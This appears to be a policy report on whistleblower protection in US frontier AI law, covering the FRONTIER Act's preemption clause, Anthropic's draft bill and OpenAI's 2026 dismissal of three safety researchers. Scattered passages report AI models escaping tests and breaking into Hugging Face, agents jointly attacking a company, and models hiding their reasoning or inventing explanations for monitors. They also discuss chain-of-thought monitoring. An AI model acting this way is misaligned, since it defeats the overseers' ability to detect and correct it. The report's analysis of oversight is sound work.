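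In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The industry's argument for one is mainly about cost. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions, so it is a poor guide to the cost of four state laws on frontier models. The complaint still has some merit, because a developer that has to report one incident to several states, under different definitions and deadlines, spends effort on paperwork that doesn't make its model safer.

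On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It has the same defect for potential whistleblowers as the Seoul commitments, because a company that ignores it usually breaks no law.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered the states' supporters federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State rules on the use of AI would have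 remained in force.

That draft did protect whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists employee protections alongside the draft's rules on transparency, incidents and outside verification. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces parts of the draft, including its whistleblower provisions, to earlier bipartisan bills. Trahan's office told reporters that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which means much the same as preempted. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

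A bill that long would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and it went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

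The FRONTIER Act does not include the whistleblower provisions. This may be entirely because the drafters were trying to give each bill to one main committee, and retaliation at work is a matter for the House's labour committee. Obernolte is unlikely to have dropped the provisions out of hostility, since he sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act by itself, the Act would replace state safety duties without giving employees any federal right to report breaches of them.

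### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. It has three tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
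| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

Several of these duties would give an insider more to report than SB 53 does. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company couldn't satisfy the law with a vague promise of "appropriate evaluations". The definition of a critical safety incident is also wider, covering any unauthorized access to model weights and any loss of control over a model, whether or not somebody gets hurt. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report the model that escaped its test and broke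 into Hugging Face if the escape counts as a loss of control, as it seems to.

At the largest companies, a licensed "independent verification organization" would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, not just whether it had followed its own framework, and would report at least every six months. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a test that leaves the assessors wide discretion. The assessors could see unredacted records and talk to staff, and would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

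The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An insider's warning could therefore lead to government action even if the danger broke no law, whereas it is doubtful that such a warning could do so in California.

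In several places, the bill relies on information from insiders without protecting them. An assessor can interview a tester, but the bill doesn't forbid the tester's employer from punishing her for answering honestly. Members of the public can report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, and an employee could use that route. However, the Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public. The bill does protect the assessing organization, which is immune from nearly all lawsuits if a model it assessed causes a catastrophe.

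### Whether state whistleblower clauses would survive

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it has no expiry date. It preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, along with rules on AI use, child protection, and government purchasing.

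The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state safety laws the sponsors are targeting. Neither the clause nor the summary mentions whistleblowers, so a court would have to work out from the wording how the clause affects each whistleblower provision.

| State provision | Probable effect of section 9 |
|---|---|
| Duties to publish frameworks and report incidents | Overridden |
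| Illinois's annual audit | Overridden |
| Bans on retaliation in the California, Illinois and Connecticut AI laws | Survive |
| Anonymous reporting channels that these laws require | Uncertain |
| Section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act | Survive |

The statutes in the last row are the easiest case because they apply to every industry. The AI laws' bans on retaliation apply only to frontier developers, so they can't use the same exception. They should still survive preemption, because the three preempted areas concern what a developer discloses, what an auditor checks and what incidents a developer reports. When a tester warns the attorney general about a model, the developer isn't disclosing anything. The sponsors' summary also describes section 9 as matching preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies", and the July bill does not address retaliation.

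Section 9 covers obligations "with respect to" risk disclosure, and courts have sometimes read such phrases in federal statutes very broadly. A company's lawyers would therefore argue that the section covers a ban on punishing people who disclose risks. This argument seems a stretch, but a dismissed employee might have to spend a year in court defeating it.

The reporting channels are more exposed to Section 9, which covers a developer's disclosure to any "person" of its practices for managing catastrophic risk. The monthly updates that California and Illinois require for employees who report could fit that description.

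The word "new" is ambiguous throughout. "New" obligations might mean any that go beyond the federal ones, or only those that a state adds after Congress acts. The second reading would leave SB 53 untouched. A court would probably reject that reading, because the clause forbids states to "enforce" laws as well as adopt them and the sponsors have named the laws they have in mind, but it would be odd to leave the question to a court.

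### Reporting a breach of a duty that no longer applies

Both SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect employees who report violations of law. If the federal act overrode California's safety duties, these protections could remain in force but lose much of their use. An evaluator who discovered that her company had skipped a promised biological test, for example, would need another violation to report.

The FRONTIER Act would also require a large developer to comply with its own framework, so an employee who reported a breach could eventually rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers breaches of federal statutes. The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois cover them too. She would lose SB 53's clause on violations, which covers only breaches of SB 53, and the quick court orders available under it, but section 1102.5 would still give her a 90-day presumption of retaliation.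 The federal minimum requirements might also make the breach easier to prove.

Section 9 has no delayed starting date, so it would stop California from enforcing its duty as soon as the president signed the bill. The federal duty wouldn't begin until a year later, because large developers would have that long to publish and follow their frameworks. An evaluator who reported a skipped test during that year might find that her employer had broken no enforceable law. She could argue that she reasonably believed SB 53 still applied, or that the company had misled its customers, but her case would have been simpler before the bill became law. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that delays preemption until the federal duties begin.

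An employee's right to report a catastrophic danger would be safer because SB 53 defines such a danger in the whistleblower clause itself. The right therefore doesn't depend on any of the duties that Congress might displace.

The tester in Austin would gain the least, because the FRONTIER Act would give her federal violations to report but Texas would still let her employer fire her for reporting them. Grassley's bill would protect her, since any breach of the FRONTIER Act would be an "AI violation". The FRONTIER Act would also make Grassley's bill work better, because the Under Secretary's rules would supply the standards that the bill lacks.

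### Trahan's floor

On 19 November 2026, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. It would replace section 9 with floor preemption, under which a state law remains in force if it is more protective than the federal one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the revision would also expand outside verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Politico reported that it would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues note that Trahan might go ahead without him.

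A federal floor would largely remove the risk of whistleblowers having no violation to report. Employees could still report breaches of stricter state duties, and a stricter federal duty would replace any weaker state one. A delay between the end of the state duty and the start of the federal one could still cause problems if the final text doesn't address it.

Which law is more protective may depend on the duty being compared. The July bill is stricter on timing, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. But SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk generally, while the July bill forbids only knowingly false ones in the reports that accompany new models. An employee who finds a misleading claim in a company's blog post needs California's rule to remain in force, so she would be better off if courts compared the laws duty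 by duty rather than as a whole.

The same problem could arise if the final bill included whistleblower protections, though the reported changes don't. If Congress adopted Grassley's terms with a floor, for example, they would cover far more people than SB 53 but lack its requirement for an anonymous channel. A sensible floor would let employees use whichever law helped them more. Whistleblower statutes often do this by stating that their remedies add to existing ones.

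The industry correctly objects that a federal floor wouldn't give it the single rulebook it wanted. A company would have to comply with the federal act and every stricter state rule, and the states could keep adding more.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has privately circulated a bill that follows the second route and includes whistleblower protection. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular review by registered evaluators. Anthropic based the draft on its June 2026 framework, which would apply only to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

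Baker Botts mentions that the draft would protect whistleblowers but doesn't describe who would qualify or which disclosures would be protected. These details matter because Anthropic asked for narrower whistleblower protections in SB 1047, although it later praised those in SB 53. The draft borrows language from California's AI laws, so its whistleblower clause may well use the term "covered employee" too, but this is a guess.

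Most of the debate has been about who could stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt one. The risk would have to be near-term, pass the usual threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the three areas in the FRONTIER Act.

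Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that this power would be very hard to use. He says the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would owe the department no deference, and the order would expire after 45 days. He doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly meet the test of a "present or impending" risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue the order first, and the developer has to go to court to challenge it. A judge can set a final order aside only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary.

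Baker Botts summarizes Anthropic's stated aim as guarding against the most serious risks without stifling innovation. Wiblin suggests, with some sympathy, that Anthropic also wants to prevent Trump administration officials, who have been hostile to the company, from using a broad power to halt models as leverage for political concessions. That is a serious reason to involve a judge, but it doesn't explain why only one official should be able to bring a case. Wiblin proposes letting state attorneys general petition the same court.

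The draft also lists the power to halt a model over imminent catastrophic risk among the powers states would lose, although Wiblin found that the leaked text doesn't connect this clause to the preemption provision. After the criticism, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption language. As Wiblin understood the promise, states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches but still couldn't halt a model themselves.

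This dispute matters to whistleblowers because the Commerce Department would need evidence to convince a judge that a specific model poses a near-term danger. That evidence usually exists only inside the company, and an employee may be the quickest source of it. A stricter test would make the government more dependent on such employees. If only one official can act, the effect of a warning also depends heavily on whether that official is willing to. A tester in San Francisco could warn California's attorney general and keep her job, but the attorney general might have no power to stop the release.

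### The next Congress

Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November 2026 and a floor vote in December, but by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and hadn't released the full text.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Rebecca Kern, a reporter who covers the preemption fight, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards in the new Congress instead of accepting the concessions they made in the old one. They would still be four seats short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and a bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

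Whistleblower protection faces fewer obstacles in Congress than preemption, because senators as far apart politically as Hawley and Schatz have already sponsored it and it doesn't require anyone to settle what the states may do. It could also become part of a deal on preemption. In November, Broadband Breakfast listed whistleblower protections, audits and incident reporting among the possible concessions the industry could make in exchange for preemption. If Congress accepted such a deal, employees in Texas would gain a right they have never had, while employees in California would have to compare the federal terms with their existing state rights clause by clause.

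## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing any secrets and suspect the company punished them for their safety work. No court has ruled on either account, but enough is public to show which parts of California's law and Senator Grassley's bill would matter in such a case.

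### The argument over readable reasoning

In late 2024 OpenAI released a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. People can read these steps, called the chain of thought, for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

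The fullest public account of what followed is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. In summer 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

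In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. The two exchanged messages on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

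### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

Later that month the company's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

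The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on Thursday 1 October, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, and OpenAI had told its staff by then. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) dates the dismissals to the same day, though they may have happened slightly earlier.

California generally forbids employers from asking for access to workers' personal messages. But section 980 of its Labor Code allows requests for messages that an employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, so the phone checks may have been lawful. They would still worry any whistleblower, because an investigator looking for a leak to a reporter could come across a message to the attorney general's office on the same phone.

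### What each side says

OpenAI's research leaders set out the company's position on 9 October, in a note that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

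OpenAI also said in a statement to NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it dismissed them.

The researchers had published their side the day before, in posts on X and a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they wrote that they were not The Information's source and did not believe they had exceeded their mandate in dealing with outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job,"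 he wrote. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work, and says she asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't a problem, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

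OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the three mishandled, who received it, or which rules they broke. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals. It isn't publicly known whether any of the three had contacted a government agency before OpenAI dismissed them.

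The researchers say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation for their dismissal. The company may have good reasons for its public silence, since employers rarely discuss dismissals in public and describing a leaked secret can leak it again. Neither reason explains why it couldn't give a written explanation to the researchers themselves.

Both sides could also be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule and also work for managers who are tired of her warnings. Whistleblower laws deal with such mixed motives through the burden of proof, but the employee must first show that she made a protected disclosure.

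### SB 53, element by element

SB 53 would protect the three researchers' reports of danger only if they were covered employees. All three worked on safety teams. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate models that escaped a test, and they worked on ways to catch models that mislead their developers. Such deception can itself be a critical safety incident under the act. Less is public about Wang's duties. OpenAI could argue that studying how to monitor models is research, and that other people are responsible for managing the risk. That would be a narrow reading of the act, especially for Korbak, whom the company had assigned to work with METR on an actual incident.

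Their warning is harder to fit into the act's definition of a catastrophic danger. That definition includes a model that evades its developer's control, but a design that is harder to monitor does no harm by itself. The researchers would have to argue that a model could hide a plan, escape and then do enough harm in a single incident to reach the act's threshold.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack another company, and OpenAI's researchers used the agents' chains of thought to investigate. This would support part of that argument, since a similar attack might be harder to detect or explain if the next models wrote down less of their reasoning. OpenAI would answer that the designs were only possibilities, so the danger was not yet specific, and that nothing in July came close to the level of harm required.

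Much would depend on what Balesni and his colleagues wrote in August. A proposal that explained how a planned model could escape and cause mass deaths would fit the act much better than one that recommended an agreement between companies. The researchers would have an easier case if OpenAI's published safety framework promised to keep its models' reasoning readable. A report that the company was breaking that promise would concern a violation of SB 53, so the researchers wouldn't have to predict casualties.

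The act protects reports to certain officials and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR or Redwood Research. Both are private organizations, and a developer's invitation doesn't change that. If Korbak's messages to METR were the only reason for his dismissal, as he says OpenAI told him, the act would offer him little protection.

Korbak and Balesni would have a stronger case if they relied on the warnings they gave inside the company. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive probably qualifies for protection if that executive had authority over him, and his post in Pachocki's channel might too. Korbak says he warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, and that he believes OpenAI dismissed him because of those warnings. To decide whether they qualify, a court would need to know whom he told.

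The company complains of conduct that SB 53 doesn't protect, while the researchers believe it was reacting to conduct that the act might protect. A court would have to decide which conduct led to the dismissals, and the outcome could depend heavily on the rules of proof.

California employers can normally dismiss a worker for any lawful reason or none. OpenAI would therefore have to prove a leak only if the researchers first showed that a protected report probably contributed to its decision. They could point out that OpenAI dismissed them within about two months of the August proposal and gave no written reasons. OpenAI could respond that the inquiry began with a news leak, and could try to show that other employees who made the same arguments kept their jobs.

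If the researchers succeeded at that stage, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Showing that it *could* have dismissed them for breaking a rule would not be enough. The court would want to see the rule, the evidence that each researcher broke it, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same. Korbak says disappearing messages are "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If many OpenAI employees used them without punishment, the company would have trouble explaining why it treated these three differently.

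Because the messages were deleted, both sides may be unable to prove whether the researchers kept the company's secrets. The missing evidence would hurt OpenAI more at this second stage, when the company would carry the burden of proof. However, solid proof of a serious leak would be a strong defence, even if some managers had also disliked the researchers' opinions.

The defence would be much weaker if the "leak" were itself a protected report. If Korbak had sent the same information to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it showed a catastrophic danger, OpenAI could not have relied on its confidentiality rules to punish him for it.

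### General California law and the federal bill

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers all three researchers as employees, so Wang's exact duties wouldn't matter. But it protects them only if they reported something they reasonably believed was a violation of law, and no statute obviously forbids building a model whose reasoning is hard to read. An internal complaint that OpenAI was monitoring its tests less carefully than it had told the public would be more likely to qualify, because misleading customers can be illegal. If one of them made such a complaint in August or September, the dismissals came within 90 days of it, and a court would have to presume retaliation unless OpenAI rebutted the presumption.

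The section also protects an employee whom the employer merely suspects of going to the government. That rule would help the researchers if OpenAI had searched the phones for contact with regulators, but by their account it was looking for messages to Greenblatt.

Under Grassley's pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the researchers wouldn't have to meet SB 53's casualty threshold or show that they were covered employees. Balesni could say that he told OpenAI's leaders about a "substantial and specific" danger and they failed to respond appropriately. OpenAI would reply that its leaders agreed with him about preserving readable reasoning, and that a possible future design wasn't a specific danger. The burden of proof would be much the same as under SB 53. METR isn't on the bill's list of recipients either, and no clause applies the bill to past dismissals.

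### Talking to outside evaluators

Koch, who wrote his article with two other supporters of AI whistleblowers, sees the dismissals as proof that companies can't police themselves. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord, which includes a commitment to outside auditing. Two days later, according to Koch, the company dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators.

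The sequence looks bad for OpenAI, but whether the company acted inconsistently depends on what the three researchers shared, which only a few people know. A company can sincerely invite evaluators in and still forbid its staff to give them things that the agreement excludes.

Employees who work with evaluators still need to know in advance what they are allowed to say. To tell an evaluator that the company tested the wrong version of a model, a tester would have to discuss how the versions differ. If nobody has told her whether that is allowed, she may keep quiet. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups, and he wants companies to write clear rules. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with such groups.

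Anthropic has published at least one such rule. In October it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. Its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the models' internal designs). An employee can follow that rule without guessing what her manager would tolerate. But the exception covers what most worried the three OpenAI researchers. Anthropic says it excludes architectures because they have a high risk of leaking and a rival could profit greatly from them. If other developers copy the exception, evaluators may not learn that a model has become harder to monitor until after someone has built it.

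OpenAI said in its note of 9 October that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. Later that month it announced a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood had worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company would announce continuing collaborations "imminently". The pilot suggests that OpenAI did not use the dismissals to end its work with METR, as the researchers had feared it might, but a pilot is much less than permanent access.

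None of the California laws or federal proposals protects an employee specifically for talking to an evaluator. The sentence on AI that Illinois added to its Whistleblower Act may do so from January 2027, but only if the employee reveals a breach of the state's AI act, not just a dangerous design.

### Questions from Congress and a suit by California

After the dismissals were first reported, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight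 bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

The lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. The company does not appear to have published a reply, and individual members can't compel one. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas once the party takes control of the House in January.

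The letter also describes an earlier warning reported by The New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

If OpenAI ever punished those two employees for their warning, they might have a simpler case under SB 53 than the three researchers. They described an existing lapse to people with authority over them, and if OpenAI's framework promised such monitoring, they were reporting a violation of the act. Sayidali and colleagues had imagined a nearly identical case, in which an employee saw the danger of a break-out beforehand and told a government body, and thought it unclear whether the American laws they surveyed would protect her at all. In California, an employee who reported a broken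 promise would have a good claim, but one who could point only to a danger would still need to show that it might reach SB 53's threshold.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and makes no separate claim for retaliation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it monitored its tests, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

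An OpenAI spokesman answered that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI developer had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the state.

Bonta describes that cooperation differently, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. His office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI employees who do so would be reporting to one of the recipients listed in SB 53. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, if they reasonably believe that the information shows a violation of law. Korbak and Balesni would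 be obvious witnesses because they helped investigate the attack.

None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI by the start of December. This is weak evidence about the strength of their case, because California allows two years to sue for wrongful dismissal and any dispute could have gone to private arbitration.

### An earlier dismissal and warnings to the press

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report by the campaign group Demand Progress. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with these concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination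 against a male employee, which she denies.

Her warning was serious, but it didn't concern the kind of catastrophe SB 53 covers. She would have a better claim under section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed the weak safeguards broke the law and told someone with authority over her. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove her dismissal was retaliation. That may be too pessimistic for California, where a dismissal so soon after a report of illegality would trigger the 90-day presumption. If she warned only of harm that broke no law, they are probably right.

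In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen insiders on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some models had reportedly concealed how they reached their answers or invented explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The insiders said the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control during tests, and some insiders wanted new training to stop. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back models "even when it costs us".

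Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many of them saw these tests themselves. If accurate, their account fits SB 53 better than the three researchers' warning does, because it concerns existing models that deceive the people responsible for controlling them. A covered employee who gave the same details to the attorney general would have a plausible claim to protection if she had reason to expect harm on the scale the act requires.

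That protection probably doesn't cover what the sources told Axios. SB 53, section 1102.5 and Grassley's bill don't list journalists as recipients. The EU's directive protects some disclosures to the press, but only for workers under European law who meet its conditions. The sources' main protection is that their employers don't know who they are, and an inspection of personal phones like the one in September could identify them.

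After the article was published, Casar said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees". If one of them wrote to him about a subject covered by Grassley's bill, the bill would protect the report as a disclosure to a member of Congress. Under SB 53, the employee would first have to persuade a court that a congressman is a "federal authority".

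## Whether whistleblower protections belong in frontier AI law

Governments can find out what happens inside a frontier developer by demanding reports, requiring audits or sending inspectors. Whistleblower protection is worth adding if insiders know things that these methods miss, and if the protection makes them more willing to disclose them. The first condition is fairly easy to show. The evidence for the second is mixed, and some of it suggests that a ban on retaliation does little by itself.

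### What insiders can add

An outside researcher can test a model once a company has released it, but can't find out whether the company tested the same version beforehand, whether it withheld an alarming result, or how its unreleased models have behaved. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes this as a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a company's safety framework and nearly everyone else, including the company's own directors and staff on other teams.

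The gap matters more now that the law relies on what companies publish. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but California's attorney general can't sue over a statement until someone shows that it is misleading, and the people who could show this mostly work for the company.

Stricter regulation wouldn't remove the need for whistleblower protections. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers should need a regulator's permission to train and release large models, much as aircraft makers need approval for a new type of plane. It still recommends stronger whistleblower protection. It notes, among other problems, that a company might use an unapproved model internally, which a regulator waiting for an application would have trouble noticing.

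Supporters also argue that protection costs law-abiding companies little. A company that doesn't retaliate pays for notices, a reporting channel and defending against the occasional groundless claim. The American nuclear industry, which has had a whistleblower law for decades, had only 106 federal retaliation cases from 2018 to 2023, according to OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates them. Frontier developers would probably face fewer, and defending them would cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a model.

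### Secrets, false alarms and candour

A whistleblower may need to reveal valuable or dangerous information to make her case. To convince an official that a model gives good instructions for growing a pathogen, she might have to show him the instructions. The usual reply is that the law should protect disclosures only to people who must keep them confidential, and the American AI laws mostly do this. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; first published in 2019) treats whistleblower protection as a way to counter trade secrecy, which stops outsiders from examining proprietary algorithms. The article is about discrimination, but keeping test results secret raises the same problem.

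People who receive disclosures in confidence can still leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Those incidents didn't involve whistleblowers, but they show that sharing secrets outside a company carries some risk. That risk is a good reason to make the channel for disclosures secure, but it hardly justifies letting companies fire people for using it.

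An employee can also have reasonable grounds for her belief and still be wrong. If a regulator delayed a release because of her report, the company could lose weeks to its competitors. That loss can't be dismissed just because a catastrophe would be far worse, since the same argument would justify acting on every alarm, however weak the evidence. But protecting someone's job doesn't oblige an agency to believe her. The agency can first ask the company for its test results, though it will need someone who can understand them.

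A stronger objection is that whistleblower laws could make employees less candid. If any internal doubt might reach the attorney general, a company's lawyers may advise staff to discuss bad results by phone and write less down. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the risks of compliance reviews, and whistleblower laws could have the same effect. But employees already censor themselves for fear of their employer, as Korbak says his former colleagues have done since OpenAI dismissed him. Protecting internal reports should reduce that fear. It also suits how whistleblowers tend to act. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first raised their concerns internally. Nobody seems to have measured whether these protections make employees at AI companies more or less candid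 overall.

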